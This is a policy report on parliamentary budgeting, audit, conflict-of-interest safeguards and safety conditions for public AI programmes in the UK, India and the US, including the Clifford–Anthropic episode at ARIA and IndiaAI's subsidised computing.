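The government asks the Commons to approve each department's spending, first in a main estimate and then in a supplementary estimate that adjusts it towards the end of the financial year. MPs vote on the department's totals, so they could not have voted against AISI's £66 million in 2025/26 without voting against the rest of DSIT's money. The Commons has not rejected an estimate since 1919, so in practice the vote is an occasion to ask questions.

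Parliament can become involved in spending decisions late. The Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, but MPs will probably not see any of it due this year until the Cabinet Office's supplementary estimate in early 2027. ARIA's money is slightly easier to follow because its sponsor department pays it a separate grant and ARIA publishes its own accounts of how it spent it.

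#### India

India's cabinet approved up to 10,371.92 crore rupees for IndiaAI over five years, but Parliament votes the money one year at a time. The annual budget papers first give a budget estimate for the coming year. A year later they give a revised estimate of what the ministry expects to spend, and a year after that they give the actual spending.

| Financial year | Budget estimate (crore rupees) | Revised estimate (crore rupees) |
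|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Due in February 2027 |

Split evenly, the outlay would be about 2,074 crore a year. The two revised estimates and the latest budget estimate, which cover three of the five years, add up to 1,973 crore, or 19% of the outlay. To spend the rest on time, the ministry would have to spend about 4,200 crore in each of the last two years. The total outlay is therefore a poor measure of what IndiaAI has done so far.

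Low spending does not prove that the mission is failing. The mission far exceeded its GPU target while spending little, which is possible because private suppliers own the chips and IndiaAI pays part of the price when somebody uses them. But low spending could also mean that start-ups were slow to use the computing or that officials were slow to approve their requests. The budget papers cannot show whether these delays happened, so this would be a good subject for a starred question.

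The government allocated 4,563.36 crore of the original outlay to computing, about 44% of the total, and 20.46 crore, or 0.2%, to the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the mission. An MP who wants to know how seriously IndiaAI takes safety could ask how much of that 20.46 crore the mission has spent. Other parts of the budget might also pay for safety tests, so safety's share could be higher than 0.2%.

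#### The United States

Congress votes NSF's money each year, mostly in large accounts, including one of roughly $7 billion for research. Appropriations committees can attach instructions, such as a minimum amount for a named programme, which gives them finer control than the Commons has over AISI. Congress can also leave a programme to the agency's judgement.

The $35 million award for the NAIRR operations centre averages about $7 million a year, roughly a thousandth of NSF's research account. That is a maximum, because NSF made continued funding depend on NAIRR's priorities, the centre's performance and whether money is available.

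Universities add overheads to most federal awards, and the solicitation set no special limit on them. If overheads came to 50% of direct costs, about $4.7 million of the $7 million a year would be left, enough to employ 23 people at $200,000 each and little else. The award excludes computing, so the money does not have to cover it.

The executive branch can also undo a spending decision without a new vote in Congress. NSF began ending large numbers of research grants in April 2025, after staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting team, judged them too focused on diversity. The cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

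### Audit

An ordinary financial audit checks whether the accounts give a fair picture and whether the body spent the money on things the legislature allowed, but not whether the spending was wise. Some auditors can also examine value for money, usually in a separate report.

#### ARIA and AISI

The Comptroller and Auditor General's audit of ARIA covers its directors' pay. Ilan Gur received between £380,000 and £385,000 for his last ten months as chief executive, including performance pay and pension benefits. The auditor can also study whether ARIA uses its money economically and effectively, but the National Audit Act 1983 does not allow the auditor to question the merits of policy objectives. The auditor could therefore criticise ARIA for failing to stop a hopeless project, but could not question Parliament's decision to fund risky research.

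Gur told MPs in September 2025 that ARIA had committed roughly £450 million to its programmes, while the annual report gives £514.1 million of live agreements and £152.3 million of spending. The figures are consistent, because a £10 million agreement over four years adds £10 million to commitments on the day ARIA signs it, but only about £2.5 million to each year's spending. An MP who compared one year's commitments with another year's spending could reach the wrong conclusion about how much money ARIA handles.

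A citizen could not learn from these figures which safety tests ARIA required. A payment to a university looks the same in the accounts whether or not the agreement requires the researchers to test anything. An auditor would have to read the agreements to find out, which is work for a value-for-money study.

AISI's accounts are part of its ministry's, so a financial audit can easily miss problems in its spending. Auditors concentrate on errors big enough to matter to a reader, and for a large public body they often set that level at around 1% of spending. When AISI was part of DSIT, which spent well over £10 billion a year, an error had to exceed about £100 million to reach that level, more than AISI's whole budget. The auditors could have correctly passed DSIT's accounts without looking closely at a single AISI payment. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, a much smaller department, so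 its spending should be easier to notice.

The National Audit Office could also choose to study AISI separately. Its report would go to the Public Accounts Committee, which questions accounting officers and covers every department, so the confusion over which committee oversees AISI would not matter. This is probably the strongest route to an independent judgement of whether AISI's spending is worthwhile. The auditors would need security clearance and some technical help, and they would have to leave some details out of the published version.

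#### IndiaAI

Under the Companies Act 2013, India's Comptroller and Auditor General appoints the auditor of any company that the central government owns or controls, which should include Digital India Corporation, and can tell that auditor what to examine. The office has 60 days after receiving the audit report to carry out its own supplementary audit and comment on the accounts, and it can also order a test audit. Separately, it can audit the ministry's spending on the mission and report to Parliament on how well the ministry ran it. The Public Accounts Committee then takes up reports on ministries, and the Committee on Public Undertakings takes up reports on state companies.

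These powers are strong on paper, and the state auditor can audit the corporation even though it is a company. However, the corporation's accounts cover all seven divisions, so a reader might not be able to separate IndiaAI's figures from the rest.

The accounts would also omit some beneficiaries. Suppose a supplier charges 100 rupees for an hour on one GPU. At IndiaAI's subsidised rate, a start-up pays 65 rupees and the government pays 35. A start-up that uses 1,000 GPUs day and night for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU hours, so the subsidy is 25.2 million rupees (about 300,000 US dollars). If the government pays its share to the supplier, the accounts will show the payment to the supplier but not the start-up that benefited. To identify the start-up, an auditor would have to match the supplier's bills with IndiaAI's list of approved users, which citizens would need too.

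#### NAIRR

Three kinds of auditor can examine the NAIRR award. The first is an independent auditor paid by the university. Any organisation that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year must have this audit, and the results go into a public database. The University of California spends billions, and its auditor treats all its federal research awards as one programme and tests a sample, so a $7 million award may go unchecked for years.

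NSF's inspector general investigates fraud and waste, audits individual universities and reports to Congress twice a year. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, usually starts a study because a committee has asked for one. It cannot enforce its recommendations, but an agency must tell Congress within 180 days what it will do about them. Federal rules give both offices access to a university's records about an award, so they could read a spreadsheet in San Diego that the public could not get from NSF, and publish what they learned.

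The university also answers to its own state. In 2017 California's state auditor reported that the university president's office had interfered with campuses' replies to an audit survey. The legislature responded with a law that punishes people who obstruct the state auditor. A private operator would not have faced that extra scrutiny.

All of these auditors would examine only the small part of NAIRR that the government pays the centre to run. If a partner company lets researchers use $10 million of computing at its list price, no cash reaches the university, and the contribution does not appear in the award's accounts. The real cost to the company could be far below $10 million if the machines would otherwise have been idle. The university cannot formally promise money of its own, because NSF barred voluntary contributions from the bids. Federal agencies that supply computing record the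 cost in their own accounts, usually combined with the cost of running the machines for other users.

The audited documents together do not show what NAIRR is worth, who gave most of it or who used it. NSF could fix much of this by publishing a yearly table of each partner's contribution, how it was valued and the hours researchers actually used. The Government Accountability Office could then check the table if a committee asked.

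## Checking for conflicts of interest and dependence on industry

An auditor can confirm that a programme paid the right amount to the right organisation and still not know that the person who chose the recipient also advises it. Accounts rarely record such interests, so an overseer has to look for them in registers of interests, appointment letters, job announcements and lists of suppliers.

### Five channels of influence

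Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts how industry influences AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers pay attention to, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, where researchers come to depend on companies for money or computing. Nine mentioned information management, or control over what policymakers learn. Seven mentioned media capture, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status, where officials defer to people they admire.

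These numbers show how often the experts raised each channel, which isn't the same as how much influence companies gain from it. The study is also about regulation, whereas the four programmes here mostly fund research, share out computing or test models. For them, it is easier to start with five things that leave a paper trail:

| Channel | How it could steer a public body | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
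| Board seats and advisers | People with company interests help set priorities | Registers of interests, board minutes |
| Staff movement | Officials favour a past or future employer | Staff records, permission for new jobs |
| Donated resources | The body avoids upsetting a donor it cannot replace | Partner agreements, usage figures |
| Shared information | A company learns about rivals or coming policy | Confidentiality terms, lists of who received papers |
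| Selection of winners | Officials protect a company they have publicly backed | Scoring sheets, panel members, award terms |

Selecting winners has no close match in the study, because the government starts the relationship by choosing the company. Once a minister has presented a start-up as the nation's hope, bad news about it embarrasses the minister too.

### ARIA's chair and Anthropic

Matt Clifford, who co-founded the investment company Entrepreneur First, became ARIA's first chair in 2022. He later wrote the government's AI action plan, which led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

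On 31 July 2026, officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to McDonald (2026), they assessed whether safeguards could manage the actual or perceived conflict of interest well enough for him to stay as chair. In August, the interim permanent secretary of ARIA's sponsor department agreed that they could. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might seem to benefit Anthropic, and further safeguards would stop the company from benefiting from what he learned at ARIA.

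The department had a chance to reconsider Clifford's position when his first term ended. He later said this was in August, so his second term probably began about two weeks after officials heard about the job. They may have felt bound by the reappointment, which ARIA dates to September 2025.

The job became public on 2 September. Clifford would be managing director for international affairs at Anthropic and lead its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. The post was full-time. Anthropic said it would not conflict with his work at ARIA (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*).

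Dame Chi Onwurah disagreed. In her letter of 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it a "global lobbying role" and the overlap "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it protected commercially valuable information and ensured confidence in ARIA's independence, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (stepping out of particular decisions).

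Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that the Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. It adds that nobody has alleged improper conduct. According to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026), Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked him to stay until 6 November to give the government time to look for a replacement.

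#### What each safeguard could catch

For those last two months, the interim permanent secretary agreed stricter terms, which McDonald set out on 18 September.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford steps out of discussions and decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly | A decision on funding Anthropic or one of its rivals | Decisions that help every large AI company equally |
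| He keeps information confidential, and ARIA avoids sharing sensitive material inappropriately | New papers about Anthropic or the AI sector | Knowledge he had already gained as chair |
| ARIA agrees no partnerships with Anthropic | Any new agreement | Existing contracts, and talks about a deal after 6 November |
| He does not use the post to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or profile | Speeches or company material that mention ARIA | Private meetings, where people already know his position |
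| He considers whether Anthropic's public positions clash with his duties, and raises any concern | Clashes that he recognises | Clashes that he does not |
| ARIA reports to the department every fortnight on any use of the safeguards | Each time he steps aside | Times when he should have stepped aside and didn't |

The September recusal rule was much broader than the August one because it also covered discussions and indirect effects through the wider AI sector. In 2025–26 ARIA spent £14.6 million on its work on mathematics for safe AI, £23.1 million on the research area that includes its AI hardware programme, and £1.5 million on AI systems that run experiments. Together these made up just over 30% of its research spending. Clifford wouldn't have had to recuse himself from every decision about that money, but somebody would have had to consider each time whether he should.

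Recusal also works best in formal meetings. ARIA's board held four regular meetings in 2025–26, so a two-month transition might include only one. A chair exerts much of their influence between meetings, by talking to the chief executive on calls and setting the agenda. The new rule covered discussions as well as votes, but there are no minutes of phone calls to check.

The ban on new partnerships was the easiest safeguard to verify, because an official could look for a signed agreement. It also restricted ARIA, which would have had to turn down a useful deal because of its chair's other job. According to Sifted's reporting, cited by The Next Web, ARIA already had commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI providers. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives handled the talks behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers, and that Clifford had no access to the talks. But he still chaired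 the board that supervised those executives.

None of the published safeguards addressed whether he would have enough time for the role. A full-time executive at a fast-growing company may have little time left for a public body that is recruiting senior staff, even if he recuses himself from every relevant decision.

Onwurah asked when recusal is not enough, but McDonald gave no threshold in his reply. He described the assessment without attaching it, and he asked officials to consider how to strengthen the new department's management of conflicts. In his letter he also mentioned no restrictions on Clifford after 6 November. Some duties of confidence would normally continue, but a published, time-limited ban on lobbying ARIA or its department would have been easier for outsiders to check.

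#### The successor

McDonald promised to start looking for a new chair during the transition but set no finishing date, and public appointments often take longer than two months. The next chair will probably have company ties too, since the post suits people who know science and investment. The department could avoid a repeat by agreeing conflict-of-interest terms before the appointment, publishing them with the announcement, and requiring the chair to report any job offer from an AI company before accepting it.

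### What the registers leave out

ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) is the obvious place to look for other ties, since it lists interests declared by board members and by the programme directors, who design and run the research programmes. They also tell ARIA about their personal shareholdings, expired interests and the interests of people connected to them, but ARIA does not publish these.

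Matt Clifford disclosed far more about his finances for his one-year post advising the prime minister than in the register of the body he chaired. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), published because of the advisory post, lists about 40 companies in which he had invested directly. One was the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing time.

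The department's list was also incomplete, because it left out Clifford's role at Hakluyt Capital, an AI-focused investment fund. He joined the fund's advisory board in June 2024 and sat on it while writing the AI action plan, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*. The department said that he had left by the time the newsletter asked about the omission. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024) had listed the role in October 2024, so comparing the two lists would have revealed the omission.

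ARIA's register can also be out of date. In January 2026 it still described Clifford as the prime minister's adviser on AI, although The Stack reports that he stepped down in 2025. ARIA promises an update every quarter, so even a register updated on schedule could omit a new job for three months.

Some of the other ties at ARIA deserve a question, though none is evidence of favouritism:

- Max Jaderberg, a non-executive director, is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Sir Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is one of ARIA's external advisers. The register does not cover external advisers.
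- Nick McKeown, another non-executive, advises the AI company AI21. ARIA's annual report of July 2026 also calls him a senior fellow at Intel, which makes computer chips, but the January register does not mention Intel. The role may have changed in between. It matters because ARIA funds AI hardware.
- David Dalrymple, who ran the Safeguarded AI programme, declared that he was an unpaid adviser to Timaeus. This appears to be the same organisation as Timaeus Research, which received the Safeguarded AI grant in ARIA's payment lists.

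The grant to Timaeus is a good test of the system. Few people work on the mathematics of AI safety, so a programme director who knows the field will know most of the applicants, and Dalrymple had declared the tie. It would be useful to know who approved the grant, but ARIA's accounts don't show this. They include a note that no other board member, senior manager or related party had a material transaction with ARIA, but a programme director may not count as a senior manager, and a grant of £186,017 may be too small to be material.

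Old editions of a register of interests are useful because the current one omits interests that have ended. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists Suraj Bramhavar, who runs the AI hardware programme, as a consultant to the start-up Normal Computing. The 2026 edition lists only a patent for him. An overseer checking the programme's early grants would need the 2023 edition.

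### Selling the interest

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired AISI and its predecessor taskforce from June 2023 to December 2025. He started with shares in four companies whose work overlapped directly with the taskforce's: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials considered it out of scope.

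Hogarth sold at the June 2023 price, whatever the shares were worth by the time of the sale. If a stake was worth £100,000 when he took the job and £400,000 when he sold it, he received £100,000 and the buyer gained £300,000. This stopped him from profiting from anything he did as chair. The buyer's identity also mattered, because the gain could have gone to a friend or business partner.

Clifford's 2025 terms as the prime minister's adviser instead capped the sale price of his own shares in Faculty. He had to try to sell them for no more than they were worth when he signed. Although he could not profit, he could still lose money if their value fell, so he had some reason to care about Faculty's fortunes until the sale. The risk was short-lived, because he signed in January and the department's February list recorded the sale as complete.

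The department also restricted his other AI investments. He could not buy new stakes, could not change the size of existing ones without written permission, and had to stay out of public purchasing decisions. For ten weeks after leaving, he could not take part in Entrepreneur First's investment decisions. These terms were in some ways stricter than those for his last two months at ARIA, which is odd because a chair has more formal power than an adviser.

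Selling shares doesn't remove every tie. Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, though he recused himself from its decisions about companies within AISI's scope. Clifford, the vice-chair of AISI's advisory board, had money in a Plural fund and held shares in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chaired. Quantum software has little to do with testing AI models, so the Phasecraft connection may never have mattered, but nobody could have seen it from one person's register alone.

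### Staff who move between AISI and companies

AISI needs people who have built advanced models, and most such people have worked for the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, now its vice-chair, had also worked at OpenAI. But AISI has chosen some of its leaders from government. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that it replaced Oliver Ilott, its founding director, with Adam Beaumont from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

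Recruits from companies know things that the government would otherwise have to take on trust. They may know which internal tests a developer runs and which of its answers to doubt, and some left because they disagreed with their employer. But they may also judge old colleagues gently, or still own shares in the company. Suppose a tester earns £100,000 a year at AISI and keeps £500,000 of shares in their former employer. A bad test result that cut the share price by 10% would cost them £50,000, half a year's pay. AISI can ask new staff to sell their shares, or keep those who can't off tests of that company's models.

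The prospect of a job in industry can also create a conflict of interest, because a tester who hopes to join a company next year has a reason not to annoy it now. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the equivalent US institute, moved to industry when she joined Anthropic in 2025. AISI's staff are civil servants, so the government's Business Appointment Rules apply to them. Senior officials need permission to take outside jobs after leaving, and the government can bar them from lobbying for up to two years. More junior staff need permission only in certain cases, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer.

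The rules on taking jobs after leaving government apply through codes for particular groups. The UK government's *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*, about a former Downing Street adviser's move to Anthropic, identifies these as the codes for civil servants, special advisers, diplomats and the armed forces. ARIA's chair is in none of these groups, so similar limits would have to come from the terms of the appointment.

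The wider concern is that governments and companies recruit from the same small circle. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, quoted by The Next Web from the Guardian, argued that people who take detailed policy knowledge to a company can weaken the state's position when it later wants caution. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* criticises a British technology sector that treats the UK as an outpost of American power. However, a complete ban on moves from government to AI companies would make AISI's hiring much harder, since few good researchers would accept a public salary if it meant closing off their next job.

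As a simple check, AISI could publish each year how many staff joined from and left for each large AI company. It could also confirm privately to its auditors that nobody had tested a model in which they had a financial interest. These checks matter more because the companies also decide whether to let AISI test their models.

### Companies' contributions to NAIRR

NAIRR's main risk comes from donated resources. Government Executive names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies linked to its researchers. When the pilot began in 2024, Nvidia pledged technology it valued at $30 million over two years, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud computing. Together, the pledges exceed the $35 million that NSF is paying the operations centre over five years. The donors set the valuations, so the comparison exaggerates what they gave up, but it shows why NSF would struggle to replace the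 donations quickly.

In 2021, before the pilot existed, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research organisations, warned in *Democratize AI?* that a national resource built on the large companies' infrastructure would increase dependence on those companies. Researchers would gain access, but the companies would gain users and keep control of the equipment. This resembles the academic capture that ten of the experts in Wei's study described.

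Defenders reply that university researchers cannot wait for ideal arrangements. Congress had not funded a full national resource, and company contributions let the pilot support hundreds of projects that might otherwise have had no computing. Researchers can also use federal supercomputers through NAIRR, so they don't depend entirely on companies. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a 2021 Stanford University paper, recommended using commercial cloud computing at first while investing in public machines, which it predicted would be cheaper under heavy use.

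The arrangement has the short-term benefit its defenders claim, though its critics are right about who controls the machines. Its terms determine whether it steers research. In 2024 OpenAI offered credits for research on AI safety and the effects of AI on society, and Anthropic offered access to ten researchers working on climate change. These are worthwhile subjects, but a donor that chooses the subject influences the agenda even if it never sees an application. A company could also offer generous access to projects that show its models at their best and little to projects that look for flaws.

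NSF could reduce the risk by letting donors choose how much they give but not which projects receive it. It could also forbid donors from reviewing results before publication. Each year an overseer should ask what share of researchers' hours the largest donor supplied, and what would happen to current projects if that donor left. If one company supplied 60% of the hours and nobody had a plan for replacing them, NSF would find it hard to criticise that company, even if NSF's application process was fair.

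### IndiaAI's suppliers and start-ups

IndiaAI selects both the companies that supply computing and the companies that receive it. In January 2025 it accepted ten suppliers, which together offered 18,693 GPUs. One of them, Yotta Data Services, offered 9,216, or 49%. Suppliers had to match the lowest price bid for each type of chip, which left officials little room to favour a friend on price. But with equal prices, officials need another way to divide the work among suppliers, and that decision is harder to check. An overseer should ask for the rule they use and compare it with the hours of computing each supplier sold.

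Depending on one supplier for half the chips is a practical problem too. If a large supplier broke its contract, officials would have to weigh penalising it against disrupting the start-ups that use its machines. A supplier might also develop its own AI models and so host its competitors' work. IndiaAI's contracts should prevent such a supplier from looking at competitors' data or putting its own projects ahead of theirs.

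Choosing the start-ups involves much more judgement. In April 2025 the government picked Sarvam AI from 67 proposals and gave it the use of 4,096 GPUs for six months, equal to 22% of the GPUs in the January offer. The government chose three more companies in May and eight more organisations in September, so it no longer depends on a single winner.

Concentrating resources may have been sensible, because training a large model takes thousands of chips at once and dividing them among 67 applicants would have left none with enough. Sarvam was also a strong candidate, since its co-founder Vivek Raghavan had learned how to build technology on a national scale during years of work on Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. He would also have known many officials. There is no evidence that this affected the choice, but panel members should declare such ties before they score a proposal.

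Favouritism is also a risk after the award. Suppose a safety test finds that a chosen company's model gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil. The officials who would publish the result work for the mission that chose the company, and ministers have praised the company. India could reduce the pressure on these officials to hold back the result by having another body commission the tests and by setting publication dates in advance.

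The citizen should ask for the scoring criteria, the panel members' declarations of interest, and the reasons for each award. Even if officials now withhold the members' names as personal information, IndiaAI could publish how many members declared an interest and recused themselves.

### Choosing a remedy

The four usual remedies are disclosure, recusal, divestment (selling the interest) and removal from the post. An overseer can choose between them by working through these questions:

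1. What can the person decide, find out or promote in this post? The answer should include informal powers, such as setting an agenda or recommending someone for a job.
2. How much of that work does the interest affect? It helps to go through the past year's board papers and mark the ones from which the person would have had to step out. If there are none, disclosure is normally enough.
3. Can the body separate the affected decisions from the rest? Recusal suits a few decisions that someone else can take, and the minutes should record who took them.
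4. Can the person give up the interest? If it affects their regular work and they can sell it, they should do so at a price fixed on the day they were appointed, to an independent buyer.
5. Does the person owe a continuing duty to a company that the body's main work affects? An employee cannot sell a job in the way that an investor sells shares. They should leave one of the two posts, or not take up the second.
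6. Who can check that the person has complied? If only the person can, the overseer should choose a stronger remedy.

The body should publish the terms on the day it announces the appointment or the new interest, give them an end date, and look at them again whenever the person's role changes. Applied to the cases above, the questions give these results:

| Interest | Remedy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
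| A past consultancy that ended years ago | Disclosure | The person no longer gains from it |
| An unpaid advisory role with one grant applicant | Recusal from that grant | Another director can decide it |
| Shares in a company whose models the body tests | Divestment | The person can sell them, and testing is the body's main work |
| A full-time job at a large AI company while chairing a funder of AI research | Removal | The person cannot give up the duty to an employer, and AI runs through much of the funder's work |

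In August 2026, officials had reasons to hesitate before removing Clifford. ARIA's chief executive had been in post for only six months, its chief financial officer was an interim, and Clifford had led the board since the beginning. Those reasons supported a short handover on strict terms, which the department arranged in September. If it had agreed the same handover in August, it could have announced his departure from ARIA on the same day as his job at Anthropic.

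## Attaching safety conditions to public money and computing

A programme that has chosen its recipients fairly still has to decide what to require of them. IndiaAI, ARIA and NSF cannot order a company to test an AI model, as a regulator might, but they can refuse money or computing to anyone who won't accept a safety condition. AISI has little to withhold, so it relies on voluntary agreements.

Funding terms can have real force. In the United States, a university that takes federal money for experiments on people must promise that an independent board will review them first. In June 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. A month later a federal office suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The office could do this without going to court because Hopkins needed its approval to keep spending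 federal money.

### What each kind of condition needs

| Condition | What it does | What it needs to be enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Keeps applicants out until they meet a standard | Someone who can tell a real safety plan from a well-written form |
| Contract clause | Turns a promise into a legal duty | A named test, a deadline, a judge of the result and a penalty |
| Staged payment | Releases money as the recipient reaches milestones | Some money still unpaid when the test is due |
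| Usage monitoring | Reveals whether the work matches the approved project | Logs that the funder may read, and staff to read them |
| Suspension | Stops money or computing during a dispute | A matching right in the funder's contract with the computing supplier |
| Repayment | Recovers money after a breach | A recipient that still has money, and a sum that a court will accept |
| Rights over shares or intellectual property | Gives the funder a say after it has spent the money | Specific rights, such as inspection or a veto over release |

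The wording of a clause matters as much as its subject. If a start-up promises to "follow ethical AI guidelines", lawyers can argue for years about which guidelines it meant. A usable clause would list the tests in an annex, require the start-up to give an outside tester the model 30 days before release, and name the person who decides whether the results are good enough.

Going to court is a poor way to enforce a testing duty. Damages normally compensate for a loss, and a ministry would struggle to show what it lost when a start-up skipped a test. The contract can fix a sum in advance, but English courts won't enforce one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, and Indian courts award only reasonable compensation up to the agreed sum. A funder is therefore in a much stronger position withholding money than trying to reclaim it.

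### IndiaAI

#### Foundation models

IndiaAI opened its call for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, in January 2025. The announcement from the ministry (MeitY), *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), lists the criteria for judging proposals, including the team's ability, the timetable, the use cases and the finances. Under "ethical compliance", applicants had to follow India's data protection and information technology laws and have a strategy for reducing bias. A fuller list in Janmabhumi adds security, fairness and "ethical AI guidelines".

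None of these published criteria requires a developer to test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. They are also criteria for choosing applicants, so they bind a winner only if its signed agreement repeats them. The promise to follow data protection law could still be useful, because most of companies' duties under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 do not start until May 2027 under the rules the government issued in November 2025. A clause in a 2025 agreement could therefore bind a start-up two years before the law does.

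IndiaAI could enforce a testing duty through its existing funding process. According to its *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*, selected applicants sign formal funding or investment agreements and receive grants or computing credits as they reach milestones. A safety test could be one of those milestones.

Abhishek Singh, then IndiaAI's chief executive, told applicants that a selected model must be held within a single entity and belong to India, according to Outlook Business' *AI models seeking govt funding must address sector specific problems*. The developer keeps the intellectual property, but the government gets a perpetual licence for public use, according to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM*. The licence might let a ministry run and test a model without asking permission, but it would not let the ministry stop a release.

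Another Indian funder, the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, tells applicants plainly in *AI for Science and Engineering (AI-SE)* that project outputs "must be deposited and shared openly". Sarvam, by contrast, agreed to publish its subsidised models after public pressure, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. This suggests that its original terms did not require publication. Publication also makes the timing of any test important, because nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

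#### The government's stake in Sarvam

In return for computing, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later turn into shares. Officials expect the government to eventually own 1–2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam*.

A stake of that size gives the government little control. Under the Companies Act 2013, shareholders need 10% of the votes to force a general meeting and more than 25% to block a major change such as rewriting the articles of association. The government would need a separate agreement that gave it the right to see safety results or delay a release. It also can't demand its money back under these debentures, because they have to become shares.

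Owning shares gives the government a financial as well as a political reason to want good news about the company, which is another reason to have a different body commission the safety tests. *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access* reports that the ministry had earlier considered taking 2–4% of start-ups that received computing, and that investors raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

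#### Subsidised computing

Researchers, students, small companies and government bodies apply for processors through IndiaAI's online portal. Applicants prove their identity and submit a project proposal with an estimated bill. The system automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU hours, and a committee considers larger ones. IndiaAI lists access controls and "regular audits" as its safeguards for security and proper use. Its published rules do not require model testing.

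The 5,000-hour threshold makes sense for controlling costs. Computing costs an average of 115 rupees an hour, of which the government pays 40%, according to an answer in India's upper house of Parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025), so an automatic approval costs the public at most about 230,000 rupees (2,700 US dollars). But the threshold does not measure how dangerous a project is. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a large open model with less than $200 of computing, far below the level that requires committee review. IndiaAI could address this by asking every applicant a short question about the purpose of the work and sending a few sensitive answers to a reviewer.

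The portal also has a public register of recipients, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, which is the kind of list that India's information law calls for. It has columns for the recipient, the number and type of processors, the supplier, the subsidy, the full bill and the length of the project. The total subsidy is 1,325.87 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). The register has no column for safety conditions, although adding one would cost almost nothing, so a citizen cannot tell from it whether a start-up's agreement requires any tests.

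#### The dispute over Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam began selling access to AI models from Chinese companies, prompting an online backlash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). Critics objected that India had subsidised the company to build Indian models. The government denied any misuse of its support and treated Sarvam's commercial services as a separate matter. Sarvam said its commercial platform runs on processors it bought with private money, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

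If both are right, the company broke no rule, because the conditions covered only the subsidised work, not the new business. The same gap could matter for safety. A condition can cover the subsidised machines, the model trained on them, or the whole company. If it covers only the machines, a start-up can train a model on public processors, move it to private ones, and remove its safeguards there without breaching the condition. A condition that covers the model, including later versions, would prevent this. A condition on the whole company would go further, but a firm with many other products would probably resist it.

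### ARIA

ARIA can include in an agreement any lawful condition that the recipient will accept. Its published lists of grants and contracts leave out the terms, so they don't show whether its AI agreements contain safety conditions.

The lists show some of the tools that ARIA uses. In January 2026 it extended a grant to Imperial College London by a year, changed a clause and added milestones, which took the total from about £268,000 to £499,999. An extension is a good moment to add a safety duty, because the recipient wants the extra time and money. In March ARIA also signed five-year contracts with members of an oversight committee for its programme on forecasting climate tipping points. Each contract is worth £34,500, or £6,900 a year, which is a cheap way to have independent people oversee a programme.

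ARIA has set stricter conditions for its research on cooling the climate. Before running an outdoor experiment, teams must have a publicly available environmental assessment and consult local people. These rules would be hard to apply directly to AI, because an outdoor experiment happens in one place on a known date, whereas a model can be copied and used anywhere.

The right safety condition depends on the work being funded. Much of ARIA's spending on safe AI pays for mathematics, where a testing duty would achieve very little. Cheaper AI hardware could make dangerous models easier to build, but testing a chip would not reveal that, so a useful condition might cover who can buy the hardware. AI systems that run scientific experiments most clearly need a safety condition. ARIA could require a person to approve any experiment that involves a listed pathogen or toxic chemical, and check the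 logs to confirm that someone did.

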